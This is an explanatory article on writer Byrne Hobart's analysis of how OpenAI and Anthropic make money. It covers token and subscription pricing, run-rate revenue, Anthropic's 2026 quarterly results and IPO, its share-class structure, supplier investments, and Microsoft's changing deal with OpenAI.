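# Byrne Hobart on how OpenAI and Anthropic make money, and whether AI models become commodities

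## Who is Byrne Hobart, and how do AI labs earn money?

Byrne Hobart is a writer and investor who publishes The Diff, a newsletter on finance and technology. He often writes about the business of frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train AI models at or near the best current level. These labs sell access to their models to businesses and consumers, and they raise capital at very high valuations to pay for the computing the models require. People disagree about whether these sales can stay profitable. Several firms offer strong models, and if customers start treating them as interchangeable, the firms will have to compete on price and their margins will shrink, a process economists call commoditization.

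### Hobart and The Diff

Hobart has worked in both technology and finance, the industries he covers. His biography on The Diff's website lists technology jobs at digital advertising agencies, Yahoo and 21.co. In finance, he worked at SAC Capital, the hedge fund that became Point72, and at 7Park Data and M Science, which sell data to investors. He and Tobias Huber wrote *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation*, which Stripe Press published in November 2024. He also writes a second newsletter, Capital Gains, which the Complex Systems podcast episode *Writing the first draft of financial history with Byrne Hobart* recommends to people whose education left out finance.

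Two early warnings helped build Hobart's reputation. *Byrne Hobart, the unlikely oracle* (2023), a profile published by Mercury, which provides banking services to startups, recounts that he tweeted on January 27, 2020 that by his estimate COVID-19 had already reached New York. The first American case had been confirmed a week earlier. In February 2023 he wrote in The Diff that Silicon Valley Bank was "technically insolvent", meaning roughly that its assets at market prices no longer covered its debts. The bank collapsed in a run soon afterwards, and RealClearBooks' *Bubbling Up* (2024) traces his reputation as a financial prophet to that episode. People remember the warnings that came true, so two good calls are weak evidence about his forecasting in general. The second call does show his habit of starting from the accounts, which he also does with AI companies.

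The newsletter's stated aim is to follow the companies and trends that will matter more over the next five years. Its readers lean towards software and hedge funds, and Hobart says it has more than 50,000 subscribers. Nikhil Davar joined in August 2024 to work on research and operations. According to the notes to *Strip-Mining the Maybesphere*, an audio edition of The Diff, one full weekday issue a week is free, and paying subscribers get three more posts a week.

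He has written about the AI business many times, including in *Does the AI Business Work if They're Paying for Content?* (2024), *OpenAI as an Infrastructure Fund* (2025) and *In the Future, Every AI Lab is a Neocloud for Fifteen Minutes* (2026). A neocloud is a company that mainly rents out computing capacity for AI. His reasoning about a single lab is clearest in *Understanding Anthropic* (2026). That issue came out on November 2, a week after Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company submits before it first sells shares to the public. The Diff's *Are the AI Labs Ready for the AI Backlash?*, from earlier in the year, is mostly about politics but has a short, useful item on pricing.

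In the backlash issue, Hobart also discloses that he is "long META, GOOGL" and "long NVDA", which means he owns shares in Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chip maker Nvidia. Meta and Google train models that compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia profits when any lab buys more chips. These holdings could pull his judgment in different directions, since a price war between labs could help one and hurt another. He discloses no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic in the issue. Hobart and his colleagues also invest in young companies through a venture named Anomaly, which focuses on defense, logistics, robotics and energy.

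### How Hobart changed his mind about Anthropic

In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart writes that it took him a while to take the company seriously as a business. He had thought of OpenAI as a group with interesting experiments that was more concerned with not ending the world than with shipping a practical product. A breakaway lab that was even more cautious and less commercial sounded to him like satire about the Bay Area. The list of shareholders didn't reassure him either. He notes that one of the most famous early investors also held obscure crypto tokens, alluding to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed exchange FTX.

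He argues that, in hindsight, Anthropic had concentrated from the beginning on one big bet, on scaling laws. These laws are the empirical finding that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth, predictable curve as its developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A lab can therefore train small models, fit the curve, and estimate how much better a far larger model will be before paying for one. Four of Anthropic's seven founders (Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish) co-wrote the paper that set out these laws. Ten months after it appeared, they left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

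Hobart credits Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, with suddenly making Anthropic hard to ignore. He adds that the public tends to judge a lab by either its best model or its cheapest good-enough model, so labs' reputations rise and fall with each release.

The bet on scaling only partly explains Anthropic's success. OpenAI produced the paper and built its own models on the same principle, so a belief in scaling does little to distinguish the two companies. The curves also describe prediction error, so a lab may know fairly well how much better its next model will predict text without knowing whether anyone will pay for the improvement. Hobart attributes some of the rest of Anthropic's success to its choice of customers, mainly software engineers at the firms quickest to adopt AI.

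Hobart's original mistake was to treat caution and commerce as opposites, and his own remarks in the backlash issue help explain why they were not. He writes there that most people who entered the field early believed AI could end the world but that somebody would build it anyway, so their one hope was to build it first. He compares this to a Rockefeller who foresees climate change and founds Standard Oil so that monopoly prices will hold down the use of oil. Such a plan needs a great deal of money. Hobart observes that the people who run the big labs, whatever else motivates them, have to be reasonably good at raising funds, because those who are not do not end up running big labs. An anxious founder can therefore be, and may need to be, a capable businessman.

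### What a lab earns and spends

AI labs earn money in several ways. Developers connect their own software to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. They usually pay by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. This is called consumption pricing, because the bill rises with use. Businesses also buy seats, paying a monthly fee for each employee with access to the lab's tools. Consumers pay a fixed monthly subscription for an app such as ChatGPT or Claude.

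Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, uses chips and electricity for every token, so its cost grows with sales. The lab pays for training before the first sale, so that cost doesn't depend on how many requests customers later send. Salaries for researchers and engineers also stay roughly the same when usage rises, at least in the short run.

Inference costs set AI apart from older subscription software. In the backlash issue of The Diff, Hobart writes that the main variable cost of such software used to be sales and marketing, so a company that had doubled in size had probably doubled its sales staff. AI also costs the provider money each time someone uses it. The cost per token is falling, but the total is rising as people find more ways to use tokens, and use seems to grow fastest among the heaviest users, though Hobart calls this evidence anecdotal. Under a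 fixed fee, the most enthusiastic customers can therefore become the least profitable. Software companies with AI features have responded by adding charges for usage or results to the flat subscription.

Two ratios summarize the accounts. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a lab is mainly inference:

gross margin = (revenue − direct cost of serving customers) ÷ revenue

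Operating margin is the share left after all operating costs, with research, training and salaries included:

operating margin = (revenue − all operating costs) ÷ revenue

A hypothetical lab shows how far apart they can be. It charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 of that on inference, leaving $6. In its first year, it sells 100 trillion tokens and spends $500 million training its next model and $300 million on staff and other expenses. The second and third columns show what happens if sales double, first with the same training budget and then with a larger one.

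| | First year | Sales double | Sales double, larger training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000m | $2,000m | $2,000m |
| Inference | $400m | $800m | $800m |
| Gross profit | $600m | $1,200m | $1,200m |
| Training | $500m | $500m | $1,200m |
| Staff and other costs | $300m | $300m | $300m |
| Operating result | −$200m | +$400m | −$300m |
| Gross margin | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Operating margin | −20% | +20% | −15% |

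In the first year, the lab earns a profit on every token but loses $200 million overall. It would break even at about 133 trillion tokens, when its profit of $6 per million tokens would cover the $800 million it spends on training, staff and other costs. In the second column, growth alone eliminates the loss. In the third, the next model costs so much more that the lab loses more than before on twice the revenue. Gross margin is 60 percent in all three cases, so a lab's claim to make money on inference is very weak evidence that the whole company is profitable.

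A lab's profit also depends on how long each model stays useful. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote in April that press reports widely described Anthropic's inference for coding as profitable, while training the next model was "a money pit", and that each model stays relevant for six to nine months at best. The invented lab earns $50 million of gross profit a month in its first year. Over nine months that comes to $450 million, which is less than the $500 million it spent on training, even before salaries. If the model sold at the same rate for two years, its gross profit would be more than twice the training cost.

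Real accounts are harder to sort into these categories. Anthropic gives a figure for compute and infrastructure, but the research firm Sacra warns that it includes spending beyond serving customers, so it can't be used with revenue to calculate gross margin. "Adjusted" operating results leave out stock-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders even though it isn't paid in cash. A company can also make an operating profit and still report an enormous net loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes a loss of about $80 billion to the rising value of Anthropic's own stock, which forced the company to revalue notes that convert into shares. The revaluation doesn't affect whether Anthropic sells a token for more than it costs.

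### Run-rate revenue

Labs that grow quickly often describe their size by run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's formula became public through Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter; the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted her report on his blog in May. It has two parts:

run-rate revenue = (consumption sales in the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscriptions × 12)

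Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost exactly a year. Each period also contains four of each weekday, so an extra weekend does not distort the result. Subscriptions renew monthly, so 12 is the natural multiplier for them.

Suppose a lab took in $1 billion from consumption customers over the last 28 days and collects $500 million a month in subscriptions. The first amount annualizes to $13 billion and the second to $6 billion, for a run-rate of $19 billion. The lab will sell $19 billion over the next year only if both streams stay level.

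If subscription sales stay flat throughout and consumption sales have been growing by 10 percent every 28 days, the lab sold about $13.8 billion over the past year, and its $19 billion run-rate overstates that by more than a third. If the growth continues, the lab will sell about $33 billion over the coming year, far more than the run-rate. If consumption sales instead start to shrink by 5 percent every 28 days, the lab will sell about $15.2 billion over the coming year, and the run-rate will have overstated sales for both years.

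The multiplication also magnifies small changes in sales. If consumption falls 10 percent below its usual level for 28 days, sales drop by $100 million and the run-rate drops by $1.3 billion. Subscription income is steadier because customers usually keep paying while on vacation. Next year's revenue may therefore be much more certain at one lab than at another with the same run-rate, depending on how much of each lab's revenue comes from usage.

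Anthropic's growth in early 2026 produced both kinds of error within a few months. Evans, who dislikes annualized figures and converts them back to monthly ones, put the company's March revenue at close to $2.5 billion. That annualizes to about $30 billion, or $7.5 billion a quarter. By the growth rates Hobart gives, the quarter that ended in March brought in a little under $5 billion, and the next $11.6 billion.

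## How do token sales and subscriptions turn into profit?

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. Hobart explains how it could grow so fast by extending the formula that investors use for ordinary subscription software:

revenue = customers × seats per customer × revenue per seat

A company that sells software by the seat grows by winning customers, selling them more seats, or charging more per seat. A lab that bills by the token can do all of this too. Hobart argues that it also gains from uneven use, because its heaviest users spend far more per day than the rest. Some of the code they write with the model also calls the model when it runs. A programmer who builds a trip planner with Claude pays for the tokens used to write it, and the planner then uses more tokens whenever somebody plans a trip. Hobart likens this later income to an annuity,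 a contract that pays out at regular intervals. His other examples include a tool that writes customized cold emails and one that clears AI-generated emails out of an inbox.

### Seats, usage and the annuity

Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat a month, with usage billed on top at API rates, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The other numbers below are invented. Suppose a lab charges that price and has 100 customers with 50 seats each. Its seat fees come to $100,000 a month, which is all it would earn under the ordinary formula. Now suppose that 4,500 of the 5,000 employees each use $30 of tokens a month, while the other 500 are programmers who each use $600. Usage adds $435,000, for a total of $535,000. The programmers, who hold a tenth of the seats, bring in 58 percent of the revenue.

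Suppose the programmers also release 20 applications a month, and each uses $500 of tokens a month from then on. After a year, the lab will be earning another $120,000 a month, which is more than all its seat fees, without having signed any new customers.

A real annuity is backed by a contract, but these applications may not last. If a tenth of them shut down or switch to another lab's model each month, about 144 will be left after a year, bringing in $72,000 a month. The number can never pass 200, because at that point the lab would lose 20 applications a month, as many as it gains. The annuity is therefore worth much more if a lab's customers build lasting products rather than experiments.

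Hobart's evidence on heavy users comes from Anthropic's prospectus and concerns Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which plans, writes and tests software with little supervision. An enterprise Claude Code user at the 95th percentile of spending spends about 20 times as much a month as enterprise users without the tool. Those other users average less than $75 a month, as Rijo reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026), so the heavy user spends less than about $1,500 a month.

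This compares the top of one group with the average of another, so we can't learn much from it about a typical Claude Code user. It also doesn't show that the tool causes the spending. Companies give coding agents to programmers, whose work might use many tokens with any tool. A better test would compare the same employees' spending before and after they got Claude Code.

Anthropic's net revenue retention comes closer to such a test. It compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. In September it was about 900 percent, meaning those customers were paying roughly nine times as much as before, which fits Hobart's argument. But the figure combines new seats, heavier use per person and applications that call the model, so the size of the annuity remains unknown. It also leaves out individual subscribers to the Pro and Max plans. According to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*,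 an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Anthropic excludes them because a fixed price can't reflect the expansion and contraction it wants to measure.

### Revenue growth, quarter by quarter

Hobart divides the history of AI in programming into before and after Claude Code became popular at the end of 2025. The growth rates he gives for Anthropic's revenue fit that division. Revenue grew 48 percent in the last quarter of 2025, then 132 percent and 144 percent in the first two quarters of 2026, reaching $11.6 billion in the second. We can calculate revenue for the earlier quarters from these rates. Growth of 144 percent means multiplying by 2.44, so first-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion ÷ 2.44, or $4.75 billion. The last column below shows Anthropic's own figures, as given by Sacra and Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

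| Quarter | Growth, per Hobart | Implied revenue | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | | $1.39bn | $1.38bn |
| Q4 2025 | 48% | $2.05bn | $2.04bn |
| Q1 2026 | 132% | $4.75bn | $4.73bn |
| Q2 2026 | 144% | $11.6bn | $11.56bn |
| Q3 2026 | 45% | $16.8bn | $16.96bn |

Hobart's numbers are correct, though the 45 percent for the third quarter was a preliminary figure from Anthropic's October investor day. The amended prospectus of November 2 raised it to 47 percent.

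Even growth of 45 percent a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. But growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Mowshowitz mainly blames the models, since users disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions a possible summer lull and customers' concerns about data retention with Anthropic's Fable model. He expects growth to pick up again.

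Anthropic estimates that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is less than 4 percent of the quarter's revenue, but the effect could grow. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5 did. A customer who switches must run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before.

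### Was the profit a mistake?

In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, 8 percent of its revenue. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that this is after subtracting the cost of training new models, and Hobart adds that stock-based pay is subtracted too.

Hobart still finds Anthropic's profit strange. Software companies started going public at a loss because subscriptions spread their revenue out over time. AI needs far more capital, so he would expect AI companies to go public with big losses. Anthropic made a profit because its revenue had outgrown its spending. Hobart writes that "this was a mistake; they meant to grow faster", and that the third-quarter results corrected it.

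The remark is partly a joke, but the reasoning makes sense for a company that can turn more computing power into more sales. The money it keeps as profit could have bought capacity to serve more customers or train a better model. Labs also have to order much of their capacity well in advance, so a lab that underestimates demand will look very profitable for a while and then have to rent extra machines at short notice.

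Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern. It attributes its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of spending on compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. The short-term commitments cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. The table breaks down the year so far. The compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from the nine-month total and Lorica's second-quarter ratio of $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute.

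| 2026, in $ billions | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |

Between the first and second quarters, compute spending rose by about 32 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Between the second and third, it rose by about 80 cents. Anthropic did spend much more heavily, as Hobart's remark implies, but so far the spending has not led to faster growth. Some of it may have gone to training, which would bring in revenue only later.

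The donations complicate his idea of a correction, because without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, again 8 percent of revenue. The effect of expensive compute is clearer in the adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and donations. Nolan reports that this margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent, although adjusted profit rose slightly.

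Whether an outside forecast was right also depends on the measure of profit. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) predicted in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that Anthropic would make more than $1 billion in the third quarter. The reported operating result fell short of that, but it would have exceeded $1 billion without the donations.

The loss may not last. It would have been eliminated if the same short-term compute had cost about 11 percent less, and Anthropic plans to replace such rentals with cheaper long-term capacity of its own.

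### Flat fees and free users

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made $26.3 billion from usage, or 79 percent of its revenue. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21 percent, up from 17 percent in 2025. Some of those subscriptions are business plans, so personal plans account for less than 21 percent of revenue.

Heavy users are the most profitable customers under token billing but can be the least profitable under a flat fee. The next table compares what the hypothetical lab from the previous section would earn from three customers if it billed them by the token or charged each a flat $20 a month. As before, the lab's price is $10 per million tokens and its inference cost is $4 per million.

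| Tokens used in a month | Inference cost | Left over, billed by the token | Left over, flat $20 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $4 | $6 | $16 |
| 5 million | $20 | $30 | $0 |
| 20 million | $80 | $120 | −$60 |

Labs limit such losses by capping subscribers' usage. Anthropic's Pro plan costs $20 a month, and its Max plans cost $100 or $200 and allow more use. Subscribers can also pay for usage beyond their limits. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have moved away from deep discounts for large businesses. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* describes how the two companies raised API prices with their new models in April and took steps to hold enterprise customers, who tend to sign one-year contracts, to those prices.

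OpenAI depends more on consumers. Willison cites OpenAI's February figures of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and 50 million paying consumer subscribers, or 5.6 percent of weekly users. Weekly users had passed 1 billion by August. If each of the 50 million subscribers paid $20 a month, OpenAI would collect $1 billion a month from them, but it would also have to pay for inference for about 850 million free users. Sacra's *Flat ChatGPT Pricing Caps Revenue* adds that light and heavy users of ChatGPT often pay the same $20.

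Advertising can bring in money from people who don't subscribe. In January, OpenAI said it would test ads in the United States on the free tier and on Go, its new $8 plan, but not on its more expensive plans (Willison, 2026). The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* describes the ads as fairly ordinary, with a product pitch in a box labeled "sponsored". To match $1 billion a month in subscriptions, ads would have to earn about $1.20 a month from each of the 850 million non-paying users. Part of that $1.20 would go toward the cost of generating their answers.

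Anthropic pledged in a Super Bowl campaign to keep Claude free of ads, and its prospectus has no advertising model, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). It treats free use as a way to find customers and records the computing cost under sales and marketing. Total sales and marketing spending was $3.8 billion in the first half of the year, which also includes partner fees, advertising and staff. This accounting makes the labs' gross margins harder to compare, because a lab that counts free use as marketing will appear to spend less on serving its customers than a lab that counts it as a direct cost.

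In the second quarter, OpenAI spent about $2.80 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent 92 cents. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent to $6.7 billion while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Free users and flat fees probably explain some of the gap, but not all of it, since operating costs also include research, training and stock-based pay.

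### Could the coding money move or dry up?

Revenue that grows as existing customers use more tokens can also fall without any of them leaving. A company that wants to save on ordinary software usually has to wait for its contract to expire, but it can limit its employees' token use within days. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America as being in "sticker shock". In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent reported AI cost savings below 10 percent. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47 percent in the following quarter, so any rationing was too limited to stop its growth, though it may have contributed to the slowdown.

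A related worry is that Anthropic depends on a few buyers. Its five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no single customer supplied more than 10 percent. The top five's share fell to 21 percent in the third quarter. Below them, more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier. This group paid $26.1 billion in total, or about $2.2 million each on average. The remaining 40 million or so customers paid about $230 each.

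So Anthropic could survive the loss of any one customer, but a general retreat from AI coding would hurt it badly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, attributes current demand mainly to coding and to venture-backed companies that build products on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Many large companies that are keen on technology still spend well under $2,000 a year per employee on AI, mostly in engineering and data science. SemiAnalysis concludes that demand has plenty of room to grow. But lawyers and accountants may never need as many tokens as programmers do, and the current figures don't show which view is right.

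The annuity Hobart describes is vulnerable because the company that builds an application chooses which model it calls. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Anthropic may also have to turn away some revenue. It estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or roughly $2 billion, in the first nine months of the year.

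Very little of Anthropic's future revenue is under contract. At the end of September, customers had contracted to spend another $13.8 billion, less than Anthropic's revenue for the previous three months. Anthropic's own commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, require it to pay $69.8 billion over the following year. That is slightly more than a year of sales at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing quickly just to cover those payments from revenue.

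## What do investors and Microsoft get for their money?

Hobart expected AI companies to go public with big losses, so Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 surprised him. An industry that needs so much capital can support several big companies doing roughly the same thing, and such rivals usually have to spend well ahead of their revenue.

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November fits Hobart's expectation of losses better. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the amount Anthropic kept after fees at about $117 billion, or 120 times that quarter's operating profit. A company that could fund itself would not need that much. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will probably burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market, so the losses Hobart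 expected may come after the listing.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, raising $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same price. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Deutscher (2026) had written in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that several existing investors thought $1.5 trillion was unrealistic.

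The offering came during a fall in AI stocks, for which Hobart saw several causes. Some companies, such as Google, were spending too aggressively, and the neoclouds might capture less of that spending than investors had hoped. Other companies, such as Reddit, faced changes in how they find customers and make money. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), Anthropic's strong first day did not revive enthusiasm for the sector, and its shares soon fell below the offer price.

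They have since recovered. The prices below come from Zinner, 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The last column scales AP's valuation with the share price.

| 2026 | Share price | Implied value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, November 18 | $83.00 | $1.50tn |
| Close, November 20 | $88.91 | $1.61tn |
| Low, November 25 | $73.85 | $1.33tn |
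| Close, December 3 | $121.04 | $2.19tn |
| Morning of December 4 | $114.44 | $2.07tn |

Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, blamed the early drop on the company's share classes, its thin profits and rising yields on US government bonds. Yields matter because most of Anthropic's profits lie far in the future. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today; at 6 percent, about $56.

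The small number of shares available to trade also makes the price volatile. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion company has about 18 billion shares, so the public bought about 6 percent of it. Traders exchanged 2.3 billion shares in the first two weeks, about twice the number sold in the offering. When Anthropic's value swings by hundreds of billions of dollars, the change reflects the opinions of people trading a small part of the company and doesn't affect how much it raised.

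### Shares without control

In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart says that equating share ownership with control is a good but limited model. His example is Robert Pera, who owns 93 percent of the networking company Ubiquiti. Other shareholders can make suggestions, but Pera mostly decides what happens. Hobart adds that even Pera has that power only in a legal sense, because a company consists of people and it is hard to make them do what they don't want to do.

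In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal power to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

Anthropic has separated profits from votes more thoroughly than most companies. It has five classes of common stock, of which it offered only one to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains. Three of the classes matter most here:

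| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Say in general shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | Yes | 49.9% for the whole class |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | None | 50.1% |
| N | Amazon, Google and other technology companies | Yes | None |

Shareholders elect three of the seven directors in general votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, elects the other four, and its trustees choose new trustees. So although the founders can outvote all Class A shareholders combined, they can't choose a majority of the board.

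Someone who buys Anthropic stock gets a claim on future profits but almost no power to make the company pursue them. If Anthropic held back a lucrative model for safety reasons, shareholders could do little except complain or sell. Hobart's point about people implies that shareholders still have some indirect influence. Anthropic pays its employees partly in stock, so a long fall in the share price would make it harder to keep the researchers the founders and the trust depend on.

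### Suppliers as investors

The buyers in the private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Amazon and Google had invested earlier, and Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. At the offer price, Google's stake is worth about $200 billion. Hobart disclosed that he owns Google shares, which would give him an indirect stake in Anthropic.

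These suppliers provide some of the money that Anthropic spends on computing. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic reached milestones for receiving and installing AMD's chips. It paid $2.5 billion in the private sale, so Anthropic will get no more cash for reaching the first half of those milestones. Google's $10 billion purchase halved the $20 billion of financing that Anthropic could still request from it. Suppliers had therefore already offered nearly half of the $26 billion, subject to conditions. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money for the rent, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

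A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic gains twice if Anthropic grows, because it sells more equipment and its stake rises in value. If demand for AI disappoints, the supplier loses orders, its stake falls in value, and Anthropic may struggle to repay any loan from it. The arrangement also makes the supplier's sales look healthier than they would if customers had to find all the money elsewhere. Anthropic does earn revenue from its own customers, so the money is not simply moving in a circle.

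Anthropic mostly rents its computing capacity, while OpenAI more often buys chips and servers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Renting spreads the cost over time and leaves the owner with the old machines when the lease ends. But a long lease resembles a debt, because the lab owes the rent whether or not it has customers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing. Anthropic's commitments of all kinds total roughly $900 billion over many years. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments in July, Deutscher writes, citing The Information.

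### Microsoft's deal with OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI ran its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft got exclusive commercial access to OpenAI's API, as PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* describes. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a much larger investment, which press reports put at $10 billion, much of it in Azure computing time instead of cash.

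Paying in computing time can be cheap for the investor. Suppose Azure charges $100 for computing that costs Microsoft $60 to provide. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, Microsoft gets $100 of equity in the startup for $60. If other customers would have paid full price, it gives up $100 in sales. OpenAI gets computing it would have had to buy anyway, but it can't spend the investment with a rival cloud provider.

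According to press reports, Microsoft would also receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, then 49 percent up to a limit. OpenAI was losing money, so Microsoft could not expect these payments soon. A separate agreement gave Microsoft a share of OpenAI's revenue, which it could collect even while OpenAI made losses.

Microsoft's license excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system, so Microsoft could have lost access to the technology just as it became most valuable.

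In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a more conventional company, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent, worth about $135 billion at the time. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. An independent panel would now have to verify any claim to have reached AGI. Willison quotes a joint statement from February 2026 in which the companies said the AGI clause's definition of AGI and its process for determining whether AGI had been reached were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that made the clause irrelevant to Microsoft's payments.

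| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever OpenAI builds, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |
| Cloud | OpenAI can buy computing elsewhere | Azure stays the primary cloud and gets products first, but OpenAI can sell through other clouds |

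Microsoft gave up exclusivity in April. In return, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales, and its income from OpenAI no longer depends on whether a panel agrees that AGI has been reached. OpenAI gave up those payments and the option to use AGI to get out of the deal, which the panel had already made harder. It can now reach businesses that buy their software through Amazon or Google, which matters because it is trying to catch up with Anthropic among business customers. The new terms also give future buyers of OpenAI stock fewer unusual risks to assess, though PPC Land notes that neither company has said whether the planned IPO was a reason for them.

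At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 27 percent stake would be worth about $340 billion. Microsoft probably owns a smaller percentage now, because OpenAI has issued new shares, including in a $122 billion funding round in March that Microsoft joined. Microsoft also bought Anthropic stock in November, so it now owns part of both labs and profits whenever either rents capacity on Azure.

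### Valuations and revenue

Investors often compare young companies by dividing their value by their annual revenue. Annual revenue in the table is third-quarter revenue ($17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI) multiplied by four, except in the last row, which uses OpenAI's annualized revenue pace at the end of that quarter.

| | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
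| Anthropic at the offer price | $1.5tn | $68bn | 22 |
| Anthropic on December 3 | $2.19tn | $68bn | 32 |
| OpenAI in its November funding round | $1.25tn | $40bn | 31 |
| OpenAI, using its latest pace | $1.25tn | $50bn | 25 |

At the offer price, Anthropic's new shareholders paid less for each dollar of revenue than OpenAI's did. This is surprising, because OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes, which warns that the two companies' accounting differs. OpenAI's consumer audience may explain part of the gap in price. OpenAI's price also came from a private deal with a few willing investors, while anyone who thinks Anthropic's stock is too expensive can sell it on the open market.

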